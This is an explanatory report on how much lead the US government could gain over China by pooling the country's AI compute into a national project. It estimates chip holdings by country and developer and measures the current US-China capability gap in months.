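# How much lead a government gains by pooling its country's AI compute, and how it could hold back rivals

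## What does it mean to pool a country's compute, and what is a lead?

Companies build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialised chips, in data centres that can hold hundreds of thousands of them. Compute is the computing power these chips supply. In the United States and China, several rival AI companies each have some of it, and a good deal more is used for other work, such as recommending videos. Pooling a country's compute means using what several organisations hold for a single project. Since 2024, a number of researchers and officials have urged the US government to launch a national AI project, or predicted that it will. They usually call it a new "Manhattan Project", after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

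Pooling compute is done partly in the hope of lengthening the lead over China. A lead is a length of time, and chips are only one of the things that produce it, so we can't tell how much longer the lead would be just by counting chips.

### Compute and its uses

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and making or using one takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Each arithmetic operation is called a FLOP. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) explains that most of these operations can run at the same time, and AI chips are efficient because they perform very many at once. Since chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, which measure each chip's speed relative to the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. A chip two and a half times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations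 a second, and *Compute Forecast* estimates that 100,000 of them working for four months yield about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At full speed they would perform roughly three times as many, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data.

Developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights using a large body of text and other data until the model performs well. Experiments are the trial runs, abandoned models and tests of new methods that show a developer what is worth training at full size. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question.

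The training run that produces a released model uses a small part of a developer's compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts such runs at 9.6% of what OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. These figures exclude inference. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. If the 2024 ratio still held in 2025, final training runs took about a twentieth of the company's compute.

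Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* shows that developers do all this work on the same fleets of chips. A government could therefore switch chips that now serve customers to training, but those customers would lose that service. The chips are not perfectly interchangeable, though, because inference depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. Dean treats H100-equivalents as a direct measure for training but only a proxy for inference. Dean also expects developers to adopt more chips designed for inference alone, which would leave a government that pooled compute with more hardware poorly suited to training.

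The companies that use compute don't always own it. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a government that took over OpenAI would acquire rental contracts and hardly any chips.

### Leads in months and leads in points

On a chart with the date along the bottom and the capability of each country's best model up the side, the vertical gap between two countries' curves is the difference in test scores on a given day. The horizontal gap is the time between the leader reaching a given level of capability and the follower reaching it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports a horizontal gap of a year or less between the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence, and the best freely downloadable models that fit on a consumer's graphics chip.

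In the debate over pooling, a lead is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, or the horizontal gap between them on a chart of capability over time. The gap in test scores is a poor substitute because the time it represents depends on the pace of progress. Suppose that both countries' best models gain 12 points a year on some test and stand 6 points apart. The follower is six months behind. If the pace of progress doubles in both countries, the same 6 points amount to three months. Scores also bunch together near the top of a test's scale, where two models may score 97% and 98% even though one is a year ahead.

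An analyst can measure a lead in months by looking up how long ago the leader first reached the follower's present level. A government, however, wants to know how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which has to be forecast. The two figures are equal only if the follower covers that distance as fast as the leader did. They will differ if something changes the follower's pace, such as losing access to foreign chips.

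A lead of a few months could matter for military reasons and for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, considers "a lead of months potentially decisive in military conflict" once AI systems far exceed human intelligence (*IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, 2024). *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a lead as room to slow down or pause when systems become dangerous. On that view, speeding up now could mean less racing later if the country ahead actually uses the time. Forethought doubts that a project founded to beat China would find it politically easy to stop.

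A country can have a large advantage in compute but only a small lead. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a defence of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, starts from an estimate that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. Yet in the scenario China trails by only three to six months through 2028, because the lead depends on how much compute a single project has. China gathers 10% of the world's chips into one national effort, while American companies stay separate and the largest has 15% to 20%. The fivefold national advantage shrinks to between one and a half and two times. The scenario is a forecast and its shares are rough, but the reasoning explains why people who worry about China's position came to think about pooling.

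### The proposal for a national project

People in Silicon Valley had discussed a government AI project for years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a twelve-month study of how to set one up and secure it. The idea reached a wider public on 4 June 2024, when Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays.

Aschenbrenner predicts that some form of government project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expects officials to realize that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would be a decisive military technology, and to decide not to leave it to start-ups. He thinks they would be right. He argues that a private company cannot keep its models safe from Chinese espionage, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He also argues that competing companies will cut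 corners on safety, and that only coordination would let them give up part of their lead to fix problems. Finally, he thinks the country will need a clear margin over its rivals to get through a dangerous period, so it should bring its best scientists together and "use every GPU we can find" (a GPU is the most common kind of AI chip).

Pooled compute is thus a small part of Aschenbrenner's case for a government project. He suggests that security alone would be reason enough for one, and he gives no figure for how much the extra chips would add. A reader could accept either his argument about compute or his conclusion while rejecting the other.

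*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's forecast of human-level AI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* accepts most of his premises, including the military importance of AI, but denies that a government takeover follows from them. History gives that objection some support, since steel, electricity and computing all became essential to armies without a Manhattan Project. Events have not settled the dispute. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach) checked his predictions against the record up to 21 May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had held up or were on track. The political ones had mostly not come about. The AI companies had not merged, and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars. Some of the predictions have deadlines as late as 2028.

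Official backing came on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended, as its first item, that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defines AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. All 12 members of the Commission, which advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security, voted for the report. For the program, it recommends that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the highest priority for government orders.

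Under either measure, the companies would remain separate, each with its own chips and a government contract. A news report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, noted at the time that the commission emphasized public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy. People have continued to use the "Manhattan Project" label loosely. Energy Secretary Chris Wright adopted it in July 2025, as Kwon and Jensen recount in CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*. Kwon and Jensen think AI calls for a network of firms more than for secluded laboratories like those of the 1940s.

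### Forms of pooling

"Nationalisation" is the usual word for a government takeover of AI companies, but The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the term can obscure as much as it clarifies. An estimate of the lead depends on which chips a government measure puts to work for the project.

A priority order puts the government's project first in line for new chips and lets companies keep the chips they already have. Under the US system, suppliers must fill rated orders before unrated ones, and orders rated DX before all others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's supply of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, about two thirds of the compute in existence at the end of a year was added during that year, so a government with first claim on new chips could assemble a very large share of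 the total.

With a shared public cluster, the government buys or rents chips and gives several organisations access. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission has elements of this. Aschenbrenner calls one version, a public cloud with a few hundred million dollars of compute for academics, a category error. That amount is too small to create a lead, given that OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

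Merging AI companies would pool their researchers and trade secrets as well as their chips. Aschenbrenner expects the companies to agree to this "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), perhaps through a joint venture with the government like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The cloud companies would have to join, since they own so much of the hardware. Other democracies could join too. Aschenbrenner's model for such an alliance is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb.

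The most direct method is requisition, in which the government orders owners to hand over the use of their chips. This gives it immediate access to existing chips but cuts off their current users. Whether the law would permit this is a separate question.

State ownership of an AI company might not change how its compute is used. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes every form of nationalisation, distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns a company outright, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes. The US government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* discusses a possible second one. A minority stake would give the government dividends and perhaps some influence, but OpenAI would keep using its chips as it did before.

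### From a count of chips to a number of months

The first analyses of a single project's effects came soon after the Commission's report. In December 2024 Forethought named the central mechanism "compute amalgamation" and listed what might offset it, but gave no numbers. It concluded that the overall effect of centralising is very unclear and probably bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) supplied figures. It defines a national project by three features: the US government starts it, private compute goes into it, and spending reaches a share of national income comparable to the peak of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Only the second feature is pooling. It is important to separate pooling from spending because a government could do either without the other. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone is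 worth about a year of growth in compute.

Such an estimate starts with the country's total compute and the share its largest developer already uses. Suppose a country has 10 million H100-equivalents, of which its largest developer has 2 million. A project that used all of the country's compute would have five times as much as that developer had, and this ratio is the pooling multiplier. If customers' needs, incompatible chips and other losses make half the total unavailable, the usable fraction is one half and the multiplier falls to 2.5.

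The gain from pooling a country's compute depends on how much its largest developer already has. Complete pooling would give a developer with a fifth of the country's compute five times as much, but it would only double the compute of a developer with half. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves a great deal to pool. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares have been growing, because they have added compute faster than the industry as a whole. A government that waits may therefore gain less from pooling, since the largest developer may already have more of the country's compute by then.

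The multiplier can be converted into time by using the rate at which a developer's compute grows. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. For a developer growing at that rate, a fourfold multiplier provides the compute it would otherwise have had twelve months later. A doubling gains six months, and gaining two years would take a sixteenfold multiplier. The invented country's project would be about 14 months ahead with all of the country's chips and about 8 months ahead with half of them, so losing half the chips shortens the lead by less than half.

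However, those are months of compute, and a lead is measured in months of capability. AI also advances through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. A project that received next year's chips today would still have today's methods, so its lead would grow by less than the calculation implies, unless the extra chips also helped its researchers find better methods sooner.

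An estimate must also subtract the effects of inefficiency and leaks from whatever lead remains. Forethought expect a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive than several competing ones. Leaks are harder to account for than inefficiency. Slower management might delay the project by a few months, but a rival that stole the best model's weights would have that model the same day, which would erase the lead whether it was two months or two years.

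A rival can respond by pooling its own compute. In the AI Futures Project's early figures, OpenAI had 5% to 10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had barely 1%. If both countries had pooled everything, the American project would have had 75% of the world's supply and the Chinese project 15%. That fivefold advantage is no larger than the one OpenAI already had over DeepSeek, and possibly only half as large.

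## How much compute does each country have, and who holds it?

Few companies publish the figures needed to calculate a pooling multiplier, so researchers piece them together from sales accounts, customs records, satellite images and spending reports. They estimate that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 72% of AI compute is in the United States and 10% in China. OpenAI, probably the largest American developer, used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 15% to 20% of the compute running in the United States. The Chinese total is much less certain, and almost nothing is known about the largest Chinese developer's share.

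### Counting chips from sales and spending

The broadest counts start from chip designers' financial accounts. Nvidia's matter most because its chips supply about two thirds of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales begins with the $102.3 billion that Nvidia earned from computing products in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of such revenue comes from hardware, splits the hardware revenue among the chip models on sale, and divides each model's share by its average price. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates about 680,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90% range of 580,000 to 800,000, at roughly $25,000 each. It then converts the chip counts into H100-equivalents.

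Epoch AI makes similar estimates for Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from weaker evidence. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, most of the ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. It has no revenue figures for Huawei, and it calls the ranges "relatively unprincipled" in a note in the data.

A chip that a designer has sold may not be running yet, because it may go first to a company that assembles servers, and the final owner then has to install it. Epoch AI estimates that if this takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. If it takes six months, the figure is about 12 million. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference because most of the world's AI chips are new.

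Leaving out smaller designers matters more for China than for the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count every chip China has obtained by any route, includes nine Chinese designers besides Huawei. Together they had sold about 204,000 H100-equivalents. The largest was Alibaba's T-Head.

Sales figures don't show who bought the chips. Nvidia has told investors that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, and financial analysts have estimated how much each of them buys. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership checks these estimates against the customers' capital spending. Analysts thought that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during a rapid AI expansion.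 Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the share to about 13%. The check works less well for Google and Amazon because they design many of their own chips, and Amazon's capital spending also includes warehouses.

Spending is a particularly poor guide when comparing countries, because some buyers get much less compute for their money. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, limiting its speed to comply with US export rules. In Epoch AI's data, an H20 costs about $12,000 and counts as 0.15 of an H100, so the buyer pays about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $25,000 for an actual H100. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a forecast that the Chinese companies Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance will together spend $111 billion on data centres and other AI investments in 2026. That money will probably buy less compute than it would in the United States.

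### Counting data centres

Another approach is to list individual clusters, which are groups of chips that work together. Epoch AI has compiled a database of over 500 clusters from public information. The often-quoted estimate that the United States has three quarters of the world's AI compute comes from the May 2025 version of this database. A news brief, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI*, says the database covers 10% to 20% of the world total. A country's share will therefore look larger if its companies publicize their clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the data to compare countries, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is public about China's computing infrastructure.

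Satellite images can reveal sites that their owners don't describe. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the construction of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. The analysts estimate the site's power from the cooling equipment visible in the images, since almost all the electricity chips use turns into heat. They then work out how much compute that power could support, using company statements and what they know about which chips Huawei had available and how efficient they are.

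Workers began clearing the land at Horinger in October 2023. In June 2025 Epoch AI judged that the first building was operating, because its structure was complete and coloured streaks in the image suggested that the cooling fans were turning. In March 2026 water vapour was visible above that building but not above a second, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building was running by August, which brought the site to an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. Epoch AI expects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

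These images can't show how many chips are inside a building or which models they are. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the rack space at Horinger is in use, a figure reported for the whole district. Identifying the chips matters just as much, because Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while OpenAI's data centres need about 1.1. An analyst who assumed that Horinger had OpenAI's mix of chips would overestimate its compute by a factor of nearly two.

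In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, using satellite and permit data. This method works best for very large sites and can easily miss smaller ones. Comparing countries by their most prominent data centres is also risky. China's Horinger data centre has only 7% of the compute of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That is a ratio of about 14 to 1, while the ratio between the US and Chinese totals is closer to 7 to 1.

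### Location, ownership and use

A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a company from a third. ByteDance uses a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle supplies. The cluster's chips count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Many disagreements about national totals come from mixing up these three ways of counting.

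The best figures on where compute is located combine customs records with estimates of domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for the rest of the world. If these shares apply to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 14 million are in the United States, 2 million in China and 4 million elsewhere. These counts are rough because the shares may include chips delivered in 2026.

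The 72% is close to the older estimate of three quarters but is based on much broader data. It is also close to the 71% of the world's AI compute that five American companies owned at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That similarity is a coincidence, since some of those companies' chips are abroad and many of the chips in the United States belong to other firms.

Estimates of China's total compute depend heavily on which chips they include. Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted by Chip Briefing. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's estimate, which includes both, is 2.8 million.

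| How China obtained the compute | ChinaTalk's estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

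Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from what they include. ChinaTalk took its figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips from Epoch AI, which is largely why the two counts agree on these. ChinaTalk then added chips from smaller Chinese designers, as well as smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding that and the smaller designers' chips to Epoch AI's 1.16 million gives about 2 million H100-equivalents inside China, or 10% of the world's total, which fits the customs data. Including rented chips brings the total to about 3 million.

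ChinaTalk also published an estimate by a different analyst, based on the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. It came to almost the same total. The two analysts compared their work only after finishing, so their agreement is better evidence than the overlap with Epoch AI. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only that its figure is right to within a factor of ten.

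A Chinese government speech, cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's article, put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second. If the figure is for 16-bit operations, a common standard, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. If it is for 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs about twice as fast, it equals only about 800,000.

Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's total. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would answer. It makes sense to count these chips separately when estimating what China could pool, because the Chinese government could order its companies to share the chips they have at home but has no such power over an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia.

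### Existing chips and new ones

A country's stock of compute is everything it has accumulated so far, and its additions are what it gains in a given period. Epoch AI finds that worldwide quarterly additions have doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5 times a year. They grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chips. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin.

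Estimates go out of date quickly because the world's total AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would become about 52 million by the end of 2026. Shipments of Google's own chips alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than Chinese companies had bought legally or made at home in total by the end of 2025.

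A country's share of the world's compute soon moves toward its share of new chips. Suppose a country has 10% of the world's compute but receives only 5% of the new chips. If the world's total grows 2.6 times in a year, the country's share falls to about 7%. Something like this may be happening to China. By Epoch AI's count, the compute that Chinese companies owned rose from about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, slightly more than doubling each year. The world's total tripled in 2025. Smuggled and rented chips may have made up some of the difference, and China's future share will depend partly on how many chips Huawei can make.

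### When H100-equivalents mislead

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines an H100-equivalent by how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second at its peak. But chips also have to fetch data from memory and exchange results with other chips. When either is the bottleneck, extra arithmetic speed makes little difference.

Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic speed but gave it very fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If each H20 counted as one H100, ChinaTalk's total for China would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million H100-equivalents.

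A fair comparison would have to rescore everyone else's chips too, which would probably favour the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index of inference performance, introduced in November 2026, that accounts for memory and the links between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year, while its compute in H100-equivalents grew 2.6 times, so the chips added that year must be better at inference than their H100-equivalents suggest. American companies can buy the newest chips freely, while Chinese companies mostly have to smuggle or rent them.

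Counting H100-equivalents also ignores slower networking. The H800, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, has slower links to other chips than the H100 but counts as a full H100. The error is probably small, since the H800 was barely worse than the H100 according to ChinaTalk.

Software is a bigger problem for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for these chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Huawei's chips account for about 700,000 of the H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count, so a modest shortfall in their real performance would noticeably lower China's total. The drawback of smuggled chips is that Nvidia won't repair them.

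The distance between a Chinese company's engineers and the chips it rents abroad hardly matters for a large training run, because the chips communicate mainly with one another. It matters more whether the chips are together in one place or scattered across many sites. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for such runs, on the weak argument that data takes time to travel between China and the data centres. A reader of the article objected on similar grounds and suggested that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are the greater obstacle.

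### Who holds the compute in the United States

Most American compute belongs to companies that sell cloud services or run large online businesses. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. longform.social, citing Epoch AI, lists just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. Together the five held 71% of the world's compute, up from 63% in early 2024.

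The leading AI developers each use much less than this. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind was using 1.58 million, with a range of 1.01 to 2.55 million, so it may have been the largest user. Anthropic was using about 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, about 600,000.

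Google owns about three times as much compute as its laboratory, DeepMind, uses. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's own models for business customers. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendation systems. Meta's chips were divided about evenly between advanced AI and recommendations in mid-2025. At both companies, pooling would largely mean taking chips from profitable services.

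Adding up the holdings of owners and developers would count many chips twice. Anthropic's chips, for example, also appear in the totals for Amazon and Google. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that belongs to xAI, another AI developer. OpenAI's total leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which OpenAI doesn't control. Including them would raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, and by 50% at most.

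If 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025 and 72% of them were in the United States, the country had about 9 to 12 million. That is 5 to 7 times what OpenAI was using, or 4 to 9 times after allowing for uncertainty about OpenAI's own compute. These multipliers are upper limits, since they would apply only if a single project could use every chip in the country.

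The multiplier has probably fallen since then. Forecasts of OpenAI's power capacity suggest that its compute could quadruple again in 2026. If it does, and the country's total grows 2.6 times, the multiplier will drop by about a third, to between 3 and 4. Anthropic may be catching up, because its spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. If Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, the multiplier will be lower still.

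### Who holds the compute in China

There is no similar calculation for China, because Epoch AI's ownership data put all Chinese companies into a single category. The limited evidence suggests that the chips are widely dispersed. *More Than Meets the AI*, by Hanso (2025), counts 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres in China in 2023, though many of these probably had few AI chips. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents amount to only about 4% of the compute located in China at the end of 2025. Even Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a very large model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

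Smuggling probably spreads the chips out further. Journalists found 70 to 100 sellers of banned chips in 2024, and one seller said companies typically ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Some orders were much larger, including one of 2,000 chips.

The AI Futures Project's early figures for China and DeepSeek imply a Chinese multiplier of about 15. This is probably too high, because ByteDance and Alibaba are likely to have much more compute than DeepSeek. If the largest Chinese developer has 200,000 of the 2 million H100-equivalents inside China, the multiplier is 10. If it has 500,000, the multiplier is 4, which is no higher than the American one.

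The following table brings together the inputs for each country's multiplier. The figures are for the end of 2025 unless it gives another date.

| Input | United States | China | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the country (H100-equivalents sold) | About 14 million | About 2 million | Smuggled chips; real performance of Chinese chips |
| Compute in operation | About 9–12 million | Unknown | Time between sale and installation |
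| Compute rented abroad | Not estimated | About 1 million (0.6–1.8 million) | Cloud companies don't disclose their Chinese customers |
| Largest developer's compute | OpenAI, 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Unknown; perhaps 200,000–500,000, for illustration | DeepMind may be larger than OpenAI; no breakdown by company for China |
| Multiplier if every chip were usable | 5–7; perhaps 3–4 by the end of 2026 | 4–10 on the illustrative figures | Largest developer's share |
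| Yearly growth of total compute | About 2.6 times (world figure, 2026) | A little over 2 times (2024–25, without smuggled or rented chips) | New chip generations; export rules |
| Yearly growth of largest developer's compute | About 4 times | Unknown | Whether OpenAI's growth continues |
| Usable fraction | Requires a separate estimate | Requires a separate estimate | Customers' needs, incompatible chips and legal powers |

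## How many months ahead is the United States now?

Most estimates made in 2026 put the best Chinese AI models between two and eight months behind the best American ones. The low figures come from popular public tests, and the high ones rely partly on tests that developers cannot see in advance. About five months is a reasonable middle figure for the lead that pooling would add to, though the gap can shrink by two or three months on the day a new Chinese model comes out.

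### Reading a gap from the Epoch Capabilities Index

To find when American models first reached the best Chinese model's score, analysts need a scale that can compare older and newer models. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) rarely works for long because new models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty.

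The index uses a method from exam design, which the blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* For each benchmark, Epoch AI estimates how capable a model must be to score 50%, and how steeply scores rise around that point. It then gives each model the capability score that best fits all its results, so analysts can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary and is set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

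Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, a one-point gain takes a little under a month. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so in 2023 a one-point gain took two months.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.33. No record-setting American model had exactly that score, but two from OpenAI were close. GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scored 156.22, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scored 158.55. Kimi K3 came out 5.3 months after the first and 4.4 months after the second. A straight line through the scores of all the record-setting American models reaches 157.33 around 10 February, which makes the gap 5.1 months.

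These figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and comparing each end with the same line gives a gap of three to seven months.

Counting from the nearest model can also give odd results because the frontier moves in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out four days apart in April 2026, with scores of 151.0 and 149.2. The first American model to match DeepSeek V4 Pro's score was GPT-5, released 8.5 months earlier. The first to match Kimi K2.6's was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. The scores differ by less than two points, but the lags differ by more than three months because the frontier barely moved between August and November 2025. Measured against the trend line, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 9.2 months behind and Kimi K2.6 was 7.6.

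The measured gap also depends on the date, because it grows daily between Chinese releases. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model on the index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, about seven months behind. A day later, Kimi K3 cut the gap to between four and five months. Estimates made just after a Chinese release therefore tend to be the lowest, and an average over a long period is a better guide.

### Estimates of general capability

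Epoch AI measured how many months Chinese models were behind the frontier on each day from 2023 to late 2025, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model caught up with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. American companies developed every frontier model during this period.

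The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found a gap of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks, two of them not public, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and it committed to these benchmarks before seeing the results. CAISI's scoring method is similar to the ECI's but simpler. It assumes that a model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty, so the model has an even chance when the two are equal. CAISI fitted both values to the results, weighting the five subjects equally, and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out about level with GPT-5.

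The gap varied widely between tests. On three mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. Chris McGuire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) notes that the company's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the answer, but its estimate is close to the 8.5 months from the ECI. CAISI's estimate may still overstate China's overall gap at the time, because another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the ECI.

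The newest figures are lower. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days. The comparison leaves out Chinese models whose weights are not public, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, so the best Chinese model may be closer.

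The 93 days measure how long China took to match an earlier American model, and China may need longer to reach the current American level. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the ECI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). About ten weeks after Fable 5.1's release, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If Kimi K3.1 Pro also matches Fable 5.1 on the ECI, China is eight points behind. At 14 points a year, closing that gap would take about seven months.

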